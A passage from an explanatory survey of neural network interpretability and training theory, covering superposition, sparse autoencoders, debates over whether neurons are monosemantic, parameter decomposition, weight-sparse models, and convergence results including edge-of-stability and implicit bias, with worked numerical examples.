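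The loss of a language model is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−2, or about 14%.

### Features in superposition

As Elhage, Hume and colleagues observed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), it would be convenient if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing. In an ideal image classifier, one neuron would respond only to red and another only to a left-facing curve. But many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous, Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), was in an image model and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

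The leading explanation was superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines it as a network linearly representing more features than its activations have dimensions. Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane whose axes are the two activations, 120 degrees apart:

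A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the two products, and replaces a negative total with 0. If only A is present, the check for A gives 1 and the checks for B and C each give −0.5, which becomes 0. The later layer can therefore recover any feature that occurs alone. If A and B occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for A and B each give 0.5 instead of 1. This works as long as features rarely occur together, but it makes the neurons hard to interpret, because the first neuron responds to all three features and the second to both B and C.

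Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Two neurons have enough room for two features, but if the features lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each neuron still responds to both.

If superposition is the problem, the remedy is to recover the hidden directions. Researchers do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary of directions:

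x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

Here d_i is a direction of length 1, f_i is how strongly the autoencoder uses it (zero or more), and b is a constant. Training lowers the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes every direction in use, which pushes most of the f_i to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. In 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, applied this idea to a one-layer transformer and split the MLP activations into more features than there were neurons.

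The loss favors a sparse description of the activations, which may differ from the one the network uses. In the example, the autoencoder can describe (0.5, 0.87) as A plus B, with a penalty of 2λ. If it adds a fourth direction to its dictionary that points at (0.5, 0.87), the penalty falls to λ. If A and B occur together often enough, the autoencoder will tend to learn this fourth direction, even though no later layer treats the combination as a unit.

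The reconstruction also leaves a lot out. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activations at one point in a language model with an autoencoder's version usually made the model perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. To trace a computation through several layers, researchers had to make several such replacements at once.

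Features that look meaningful aren't strong evidence by themselves either. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, note that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that, when analyzed with standard statistics, showed activity related to social emotions. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against an explicit alternative.

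Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions whether a direction has one meaning. Hewitt trained a single list of numbers that, when added to a language model's activations, steers the model towards four different tasks depending only on the strength used. If the direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should have strengthened the same effect. Hewitt searched for lists that do this, so the result shows that directions can behave this way but not how often they do.

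Even a perfect dictionary would leave the weights hard to read. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that features have to pass through the same narrow residual stream, which creates connections between unrelated features. In the example, a layer that writes A changes the check for B by −0.5. Someone reading the weights would see a sizeable link from A to B, though it has no useful function. The researchers call such links interference weights. In August 2026, they still assumed that neurons are polysemantic.

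### The argument that neurons were readable all along

Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026 as a working hypothesis. Cammarata argues that the field, Cammarata included, misdiagnosed superposition. One part of the argument concerns the original evidence, a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 in InceptionV1, an image model. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread out over several unrelated dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. This is a serious objection because superposition requires a later part of the network to read the combination. In the example with three features, the two activations represent A only because a later layer can check for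 it.

A retraining experiment also supports the argument. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements that other researchers had later developed to help deep layers learn. The model's size and training data stayed the same, but 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If the original neurons had mixed unrelated things because there were too few of them, the same number of neurons should have mixed them again after retraining. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

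Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new uses that each resemble an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would call the neuron polysemantic.

For language models, the essay relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Each neuron in such a model computes two weighted sums, passes one through a gate that shuts out most negative values, and multiplies the results. The product can be positive or negative, and the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions, so Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. In the audit, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

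Those figures are far above earlier ones. In 2023 *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron of its small model 0 points out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The models, tools and criteria have changed since then, so the comparison can't show how much the neurons have improved. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations a reader includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The image experiments are the stronger evidence because Cammarata changed one thing and kept the size and the data fixed.

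Other researchers had already begun to return to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description based on MLP neurons can be as sparse as one based on autoencoder features. They also used neurons to trace how a model arrives at an output.

### Switching off the weakest 92.2%

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. The picked experts have 4,096 neurons in total per layer. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would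 raise the loss to 2.058 and lower the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

The experiment shows that someone who wants to explain one prediction can ignore most neurons with little loss of accuracy. It doesn't show that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons, because the choice of neurons changes with every token, and a neuron that hardly matters for one word may be indispensable for the next. The result also supports a narrower way of describing a neuron. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so a description of only those extremes covers most of what the neuron does.

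inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that this count leaves some neurons out. The model also has a shared expert that is active on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If one ranks all the active neurons together, 12% are enough for the same rise in loss.

The objection about size is more damaging. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each needs per token to keep the loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of dense models (models without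 a router), by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. An explanation can therefore get longer even as the share of neurons falls, and nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to understand why a model chose one word.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert's neurons process only the tokens the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

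### Testing the descriptions

A description of a neuron is of little use unless it helps predict something. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a plain-language description of it. Another language model, the judge, then made predictions from the description.

In the detection test, the judge read passages and predicted whether the neuron would activate. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. A vague description of the neuron may be enough to achieve this, because a random passage rarely resembles one that activates the neuron. Even an accurate judge can also produce mostly false positives when activations are rare. Suppose a neuron activates strongly on one passage in a thousand, and the judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly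 flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would strongly activate the neuron.

In the harder simulation test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then substituted the activations that the judge had predicted token by token. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that any replacement could undo. For example, if switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and a replacement could undo at most 0.008 of that, a score of 73% would mean undoing about 0.006. The descriptions therefore capture most, but by no means all, of a neuron's useful effect.

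The descriptions also helped the researchers write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Because the descriptions were written without this text, the result is good evidence that they identify what drives the neurons. It doesn't show that nothing else activates them. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are polysemantic, although most have either a single function or one that far outweighs the others.

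testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that all such results depend on which texts the researchers used. One reason to interpret a model is to foresee problems in situations that nobody has tested. The post suggests trying the descriptions on nonsense, on patterns that the model has to learn within a single prompt, on strange tokens known to cause odd behaviour, on system prompts, and on attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Until someone does, the evidence for the descriptions mostly concerns ordinary use.

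Much of the disagreement about polysemantic neurons may come from looking only at what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. It promotes the token "John" in both, for the program John the Ripper in the first and the Gospel writer in the second. An automatic description of when the neuron activates didn't mention John. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

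Shone and Dunlap also addressed the objection that facts are distributed over many neurons. They found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so a reader can understand what each one contributes.

### Splitting the weights

A one-sentence description of a neuron, even a correct one, leaves most of the neuron's weights unexplained. In a small transformer whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, each neuron has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights. Neurons also exist only in the MLP layers, so their descriptions don't cover the attention layers. Parameter decomposition methods start from the weights and can be used on both kinds of layer.

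These methods look for components that meet three demands:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- The model needs only a few of them on any one input.
- Each component is simple.

Suppose a layer has inputs x and y, and its two outputs are 3x + y and x + 3y. We can split the layer by input, so that x contributes 3x to the first output and x to the second, while y contributes y and 3y. We can also split it into one component that adds 2(x + y) to both outputs and another that adds x − y to the first output and subtracts it from the second. Both splits add up to the original layer. Now suppose that in the training data x and y are always either equal or opposite. The x − y component contributes nothing when they are equal, and the x + y component contributes nothing when they are opposite. Splitting by input therefore needs two components for each training example, while the second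 split needs only one and better describes how the layer handles the data.

Each component in this example is as simple as a piece of a weight matrix can be. It computes one weighted sum of the inputs and adds fixed multiples of that sum to the outputs. Mathematicians call such a piece a rank-one matrix, and the whole decomposition of a weight matrix W is

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where v_c holds the weights of the sum, u_c holds the multiples, and Δ is whatever the pieces fail to cover, which training keeps small.

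The first method of this type, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used components as large as the whole network, so each took up as much memory as the model. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, used rank-one pieces called subcomponents and tested them by removing random combinations. Researchers used both methods mainly on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition and applied it to a small but complete language model.

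### Why the unneeded parts must be removable in any combination

A decomposition can meet the three demands and still be worthless. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that has a separate component for every training input. Each component reproduces the model's output on its own input, and one leftover component makes the total equal the original weights. Only one component is necessary for each input, but together they are just a lookup table that explains nothing about how the model works.

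They therefore add a fourth requirement, that the unneeded components can be removed or weakened in any combination without changing the output. The lookup table fails this test, because leaving in some of the components for other inputs would ruin the result. The requirement also detects components that cancel out. If one adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score by 5, so the model uses both.

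To apply this requirement, the method uses a second neural network to estimate the importance g of each subcomponent on each token, from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a number between g and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method samples them. The stochastic version picks the strengths at random. The adversarial version also searches for the strengths that change the model's output most, and training then adjusts the subcomponents so that even these strengths change it little. Further penalties keep the number of important subcomponents small. They also limit how often any one subcomponent is important, since one that is active on many different inputs may combine several functions.

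Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on ordinary text. They split its 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert tokens to numbers and back, which they left whole. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, the decomposition used 9,972, and on average 205 of these were important for a given token.

How well the subcomponents reproduce the model depends on what happens to the unimportant ones:

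| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of the original training compute that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with any importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss of accuracy looks small in the second column, where the typical probability of the right token falls from 6.7% to 5.3% when only the important subcomponents are used. It looks large in the third because the last improvements in a language model's loss take most of the training, and what the model learned in that time is largely missing from the short description. However, this decomposition covers a whole model, whereas the comparable autoencoder figure that Bushnaq and colleagues cite, 10%, came from replacing a single layer of GPT-4.

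The adversarial results are weaker. The researchers measured the difference between the original and altered predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when they agree. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, 25 after 160 steps, and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore change the output completely. Bushnaq and colleagues think that a decomposition shouldn't have to survive an unlimited search, because an adversary can exploit random noise in parts that have almost no influence on the output in normal use. But they don't know how much robustness is enough, and they expect that better methods can achieve much more than theirs did.

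The method did better in other tests. When the researchers gave it between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, it still used 6,500 to 7,000 of them. By contrast, transcoders, which are related to the sparse autoencoder and imitate what a layer computes, used more features whenever more were available. The method's stable count suggests that the number reflects something about the model, though two runs might still find different parts. Once the researchers ignored subcomponents with very low importance, the rest were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders' features. In the attention layers, the researchers found a pair of subcomponents that directs attention to recent tokens through several attention heads, the units that researchers had usually studied one at a time. They also changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing one subcomponent by hand.

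Linsefors (2026), who worked on the decomposition, applies these results to the dispute about neurons in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. The model has 12,288 MLP neurons, more than the 9,972 subcomponents in use in its MLP and attention layers combined. If the neurons held many more features than there are neurons, one would expect more subcomponents in use. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, which would reconcile Cammarata's evidence with the interference that Turner and colleagues describe in the residual stream. The count is only suggestive, because a decomposition that misses much of what the model learned late in training may also miss many rarely used parts.

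### Models with few weights, and the meaning of a single weight

Researchers can also train a network so that its weights are easier to read, which applies Rudin's advice about building readable models to transformers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues. After each training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually lowers the share it keeps, in some models to less than 1%. Each neuron then receives input from far fewer others, and the circuit behind a given behaviour becomes much smaller.

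The sparse models are less capable than ordinary ones and take much more compute to train. Making a sparse model larger can offset some of this, because its circuits can be much smaller than those of a smaller model at the same level of performance. But sparse models have proved difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and leading open models have many billions.

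In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used such models to test whether a single weight can be explained on its own. They switched off one weight at a time, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model propose up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. For example, it proposed that one weight in a model trained on Python code matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

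The test for a rule switches the weight off everywhere and then restores it only where the rule applies. For the "import" weight, this repaired 100% of the damage, and restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply repaired none. A rule passes if it applies to no more than half of all tokens, the first figure is at least 75%, and the second is at most 25%. A random rule that applied to half of the tokens would score about 50% on both.

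Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim put the share of nonzero weights with such a rule at 12 to 31% in the sparse models. This range lies between the results of a looser check, on one fresh sample of text, and a stricter one, which requires a reliably high average over ten:

| Model | Passed on one fresh sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
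| Dense, same design, same stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories provide the most informative comparison, since they differ only in whether most of their weights had to be zero. On the stricter check, the share of weights explained is more than six times as high in the sparse model as in the other. The absolute figures are less certain because they changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model was used to propose the rules.

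Some weights may go unexplained only because the rules are too simple. One weight helps the code model avoid closing a quotation that is still open. The best rule that looked only at the current token scored −0.98, worse than useless, but a rule that could look back eight tokens scored 0.83. The rules also can't refer to meaning, such as whether a phrase is about a person, so weights that depend on meaning count as unexplained.

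Examining single weights can also reveal more than labeling the whole neuron. One neuron in the sparse story model appears to detect verbs of speech. Of its 86 nonzero incoming weights, 20 had measurable effects. Some raise its activation for words like "whispered", while others lower it for "thought" and "believed", and several respond to commas and full stops. The neuron's activations alone would not show how these influences cancel out.

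### How far this meets Lipton's definition

Language models meet Lipton's demand for readable inputs, because anyone can read the tokens. Lipton also wanted the parameters and calculations explained, which is harder.

Autoencoder features don't help much with the rest, since they belong to a second model that only approximates the first. Someone could explain every feature without explaining a single weight of the original network. The features are evidence that the network's activations contain readable information, which is a weaker property than decomposability.

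Neurons are calculations that the network actually performs, and if Cammarata's audit holds up, most of them have a short explanation. But the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons by inneratom-ai's figures, so an unexplained 2% would be about 26,000. An auditor looking for one harmful rule would need to know that none of those neurons implements it.

Parameter decomposition comes closest to Lipton's definition in scope, because its components account for the weights of both attention and MLP layers. But it has done so only for a very small model, and even that model has 9,972 subcomponents, more than twice the 4,456 terms of the hospital readmission model, which is already too long to read in full. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not yet explained how the subcomponents combine in the network's computation.

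The study of single weights applies Lipton's requirement for parameters almost literally, and ordinary dense models don't meet it. The sparse models do better, but most of their nonzero weights still have no verified rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, whereas a reader of the exam model also knows what the weight of 9 does.

The explanations also differ in kind from those of an additive model. The asthma curve in the pneumonia model is the calculation itself, whereas a description of a neuron is a hypothesis about the calculation and can be wrong on inputs that nobody has tested.

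## The case for trusting a model because its training is understood

When experts read a model's curves or describe its neurons, they learn about one set of trained weights, but many models are retrained often. Suppose a group of hospitals retrains its readmission model every night on the day's records. If experts need a week to read the curves, the model changes seven times before they finish, and nobody has inspected the data behind the new versions. Only the training algorithm stays the same, so the hospitals can trust tomorrow's model only as far as somebody knows what the algorithm does with data that nobody has seen.

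The strongest argument for algorithmic transparency of training is that a proof about the algorithm covers every future version of the model. Such transparency may also be easier to achieve than an explanation of the model's parts. Vijayaraghavan and Badea loosely rank kinds of interpretability by how hard they are to build into a system, and place algorithmic transparency below decomposability.

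### The theorem for linear models

Put the inputs of n training examples in a table X, with one row per example and a column of ones for the constant b. Let y be the list of outcomes and w the list of parameters. The squared loss is

L(w) = (1/n) ‖Xw − y‖²

Three things are true of it:

- The loss is convex for every possible dataset, even in the stricter sense that a straight line between two points on the error surface never passes below it.
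- The minimum is unique exactly when no column of X is a weighted sum of the other columns.
- Gradient descent reaches a minimum from any starting point if its step size η is below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest curvature of the loss.

In any direction v of length 1, the curvature of the loss is (2/n)‖Xv‖². This is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and the surface never bends downwards. The curvature is zero only if Xv = 0, which means that at least one column of X is redundant. If no column is redundant, the surface bends upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Gradient descent acts independently along a set of perpendicular directions called eigenvectors. In a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/λ.

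For the exam model, the two curvatures are about 11.1 and 0.24, so the step size must be below 0.18. With the step size of 0.1 used earlier, the factors are −0.11 and 0.976. The distance in the steep direction almost vanishes after two steps, while the distance in the shallow direction takes about 29 steps to halve. With a step size of 0.2, the factor in the steep direction is −1.22, so each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. After ten steps, the distance is seven times what it was at the start.

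The curvatures depend on the inputs but not on the outcomes, so a program that retrains the model every night can compute them before training, choose a safe step size, and alert somebody if one of them is zero. An outsider can also check the result, because if the gradient is zero at the published weights, no other weights fit the data better. With a non-convex loss, a zero gradient might only indicate a poor local minimum or a flat spot.

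The theorem applies to any model that is linear in its parameters, even if it isn't linear in its inputs. This includes an additive model whose curves are step functions with fixed intervals, because its parameters are the heights of the steps. Adding 5 to every step of one curve and subtracting 5 from the baseline doesn't change the model's predictions. Developers remove this redundancy by shifting each curve to average zero.

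However, the theorem guarantees only the best fit to the records. An algorithm with this guarantee would find the misleading asthma rule every time the hospitals retrained on the pneumonia data. The best fit also depends on which inputs the developers include. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include signs of old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

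### When there is no best solution

Lipton wrote that training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution even on unseen datasets. This is too strong, because some datasets have no best solution. Suppose two students who studied for 1 and 2 hours failed an exam, and two who studied for 3 and 4 hours passed. Logistic regression with its boundary fixed at 2.5 hours predicts the probability of passing as

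p = 1/(1 + e^(−w(hours − 2.5)))

As with language models, the loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability given to the actual outcome.

| w | Loss | Predicted chance of passing after 2.6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0034 | 73% |
| 100 | about 10⁻²² | 99.995% |

This loss is convex but has no minimum, because every increase in w brings it closer to zero without reaching it. Gradient descent therefore keeps raising w, ever more slowly, and the prediction for a student who studied for 2.6 hours depends on when training stops. The problem arises whenever a boundary separates the two outcomes perfectly, which happens easily with few examples or many inputs. A single exception, such as a student who passed after 2 hours, would give the loss a minimum at a finite w.

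### When there are too many best solutions

Now suppose a machine has two temperature sensors whose readings, x₁ and x₂, have always been equal. In the first of two records, both sensors read 1 and the outcome y was 2. In the second, both read 3 and y was 6. A linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits these records perfectly with any weights that sum to 2, so the error surface is a trough with a flat floor rather than a bowl with a single lowest point.

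Then the second sensor fails, and the new input is (3, 0). The weights (2, 0) predict 6, while the weights (0, 2) predict 0. Both models have zero training loss, and we couldn't use other past records to tell which one is right, because the sensors agreed in those too.

Ridge regression makes the answer unique by adding a penalty on the squared weights. With a penalty strength of 1, training minimises

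(sum of squared errors) + w₁² + w₂²

The two inputs are interchangeable, so both weights take the same value w. The squared readings add up to 1 + 9 = 10, so the total is 10(2 − 2w)² + 2w². The total is smallest when 84w = 80, so each weight is 20/21 and the prediction for (3, 0) is about 2.86.

Training now has exactly one solution and reaches it reliably, but nothing has shown that this solution is right. If only the first sensor matters, the correct prediction is 6. The model's prediction also depends on choices unrelated to the machine. It is 0.5 with a penalty strength of 100 and almost 3 with a very weak penalty. Recording the second sensor in half-degrees, which doubles its numbers, changes the prediction under a very weak penalty to about 1.2.

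The more useful effect of ridge regression is stability. Suppose the second sensor had read 3.01 instead of 3 in the second record. The inputs are no longer redundant, so the solution is unique even without a penalty, with weights of (2, 0) and a prediction of 6 for (3, 0). But if the second outcome had also been 6.02 instead of 6, the unique weights would be (0, 2) and the prediction would be 0. A tiny measurement error can therefore reverse the model even when every condition of the theorem holds. Ridge regression with a penalty strength of 1 predicts 2.85 in one case and 2.86 in the other. This stability is useful for a model that is retrained every night, but it isn't evidence that 2.85 is correct.

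### Networks wide enough to behave like linear models

Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody understood why deep learning's training procedures worked, and that nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. Researchers have since proved convergence for some networks, mostly very wide ones.

Width helps because many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Take a network whose output is the sum of a million neurons' outputs, divided by 1,000. Raising every neuron's output by 0.001 raises the sum by 1,000 and the network's output by 1. Such a network can fit its training data while every weight stays close to its random starting value. Over such short distances its output is almost a straight-line function of the weights:

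f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ is the list of all weights, θ₀ is its starting value, and ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The right-hand side is linear in θ, so the model trains like a linear regression whose inputs are the numbers in ∇f(x; θ₀).

Training then depends on the neural tangent kernel, the product ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀) for each pair of training examples. It measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the prediction for x. If the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of these products is positive, training with small enough steps drives the error on every training example to zero. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that one can also calculate the final model by solving a form of ridge regression.

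The drawback is that the neurons hardly change. In this "lazy" regime, the network keeps its initial random features and only learns how to combine them. Ordinary networks learn new features, such as the ones researchers look for when they study a network's parts. The lazy theory also tends to overestimate how much data a network needs, according to Simon and colleagues. Its guarantee is therefore valid, but it applies to a kind of network that developers seldom want.

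Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, removed this drawback for infinitely wide networks. They scaled the starting weights and step sizes so that every layer learns new features, and proved that the features of different training examples stay linearly independent, meaning that no example's list of neuron outputs is a weighted sum of the other examples' lists. Each training step changes the final layer's weights by a sum of these lists, each multiplied by the error signal for its example. Because the lists are independent, this change is zero only if every error signal is zero. So if training converges, it converges to a global minimum of the training loss.

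Chen and colleagues did not prove that training settles down. The argument also relies on infinite width. A layer with 8,000 neurons can produce at most 8,000 linearly independent lists, whereas developers train large language models on trillions of tokens. The argument can't apply directly to a network with far fewer neurons in a layer than training examples.

Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, proved a result for deep networks of finite width whose weights may move far from their starting values. They studied a version of gradient descent with random noise and a penalty on large weights. The noise makes the proof possible. It lets them bound how far the distribution of possible weights drifts from the random distribution at the start, so anything extremely rare at the start stays rare. For example, if a one-in-a-trillion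 share of random networks has a defective tangent kernel, their inequality can limit the chance of a defect at any later moment to about one in a million, times a constant. With the kernel under control, the expected loss obeys

expected loss at time t ≤ (starting loss − floor) × e^(−ct) + floor

The rate c grows with the width of the network. The floor is a level of loss below which the theorem guarantees nothing. Reducing the noise can lower the floor but requires a wider network. For shallow networks, Tsipory and colleagues also proved that the loss reaches zero if the noise is eventually removed.

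The required width grows somewhat faster than the square of the number of training examples, so ten times as much data requires more than a hundred times as many neurons per layer. The theorem also assumes a single output, squared loss, smooth neurons and training in continuous time, whereas real training takes separate steps. It is a substantial advance on the lazy theory, but it doesn't cover any large model in use.

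### Training at the edge of stability

The theorem for linear models requires a step size η below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest curvature of the loss. In a neural network the curvatures change as the weights move, so checking this condition once doesn't guarantee that it holds throughout training. Researchers call the largest curvature at the current weights the sharpness. Classical analyses assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training, because each step then lowers the loss.

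In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and other researchers reported that neural networks typically violate this assumption. When they trained networks on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered there, which they called the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows a typical case, an image model trained with a step size of 0.01. Around step 2,900, its sharpness passed 2/0.01 = 200. The weights began to swing back and forth by increasing amounts, as they do in the exam model when the step is too large, and the loss rose. Then the sharpness suddenly dropped below 200 and the swings died down. This cycle repeated, but the loss still fell over thousands of steps.

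A loss with only two parameters shows why training recovers. It is a simplified version of an example by Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*:

L(x, y) = ½yx² − 0.01y

One can picture it as a valley, with x the position across it and y the position along it. The curvature across the valley is y, so the sides get steeper as y increases. With a step size of 0.3, gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 0.3y and adds 0.3 × (0.01 − x²/2) to y. While x is small, y creeps upwards. Once y passes 2/0.3 = 6.67, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. When x is more than about 0.14 from zero, x²/2 exceeds 0.01, so y falls and the overshooting moves the weights to a flatter part of the valley. Once the curvature is back below 6.67, x shrinks again.

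In a real network many directions can oscillate at once, and the exact path is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe its average over time by a smooth curve called the central flow. When a single direction oscillates, the flow is

dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

∇L is the gradient of the loss, S is the sharpness, and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. The second term lowers the sharpness, and σ² is exactly large enough to keep S at 2/η. In the valley example σ² is 0.02, so a typical swing is 0.14, the size at which y stops rising. The loss along the central flow never increases, which explains how training makes progress while the measured loss fluctuates.

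Cohen and colleagues tested central flows on six kinds of network, including a transformer. They ran the flow and the real training from the same starting weights, and the two generally stayed close over long periods. The match was worse with large step sizes, with neurons whose response has a sharp corner, and with the usual loss function for classification. They processed all the data at every step because that is the simplest case and should be understood before training on small batches. Computing the flow takes far more computation than training does, so they used only small networks, and a central flow is a way to explain training rather than a practical way to predict it.

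The derivation was also informal. Berthier has since found that the central flow appears as the limit of gradient descent in valleys whose sides are very steep compared with the slope along the floor. Berthier calls this result a conjecture with strong supporting evidence, because the method produces the limit without proving convergence. The result also assumes that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η, which is false in some artificial examples. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, extended central flows to Adam and AdamW, two training algorithms that adjust the step size for each weight and are closer to what language model developers use.

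All this answers much of Lipton's first complaint, that nobody understood why the procedures work. It does less to answer the second, because a loss that falls on average can still settle at a poor value. No one has fully explained why the sharpness of realistic networks rises, either.

### Which solution gradient descent reaches

Like the model with two sensors, large networks usually have many solutions that fit the training data equally well. The training algorithm partly determines which one a network reaches, an effect called implicit bias.

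For the sensors, we can calculate the bias exactly. The two readings are equal in every record, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, and their difference stays constant. Starting from weights of (0, 0), training ends at (1, 1), and the model predicts 3 for the input (3, 0). Starting from (5, 0), training ends at (3.5, −1.5), and the model predicts 10.5. Starting from zero leads to the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is also the limit of ridge regression as its penalty goes to zero. The algorithm and starting point together therefore act like a penalty, even though none was added.

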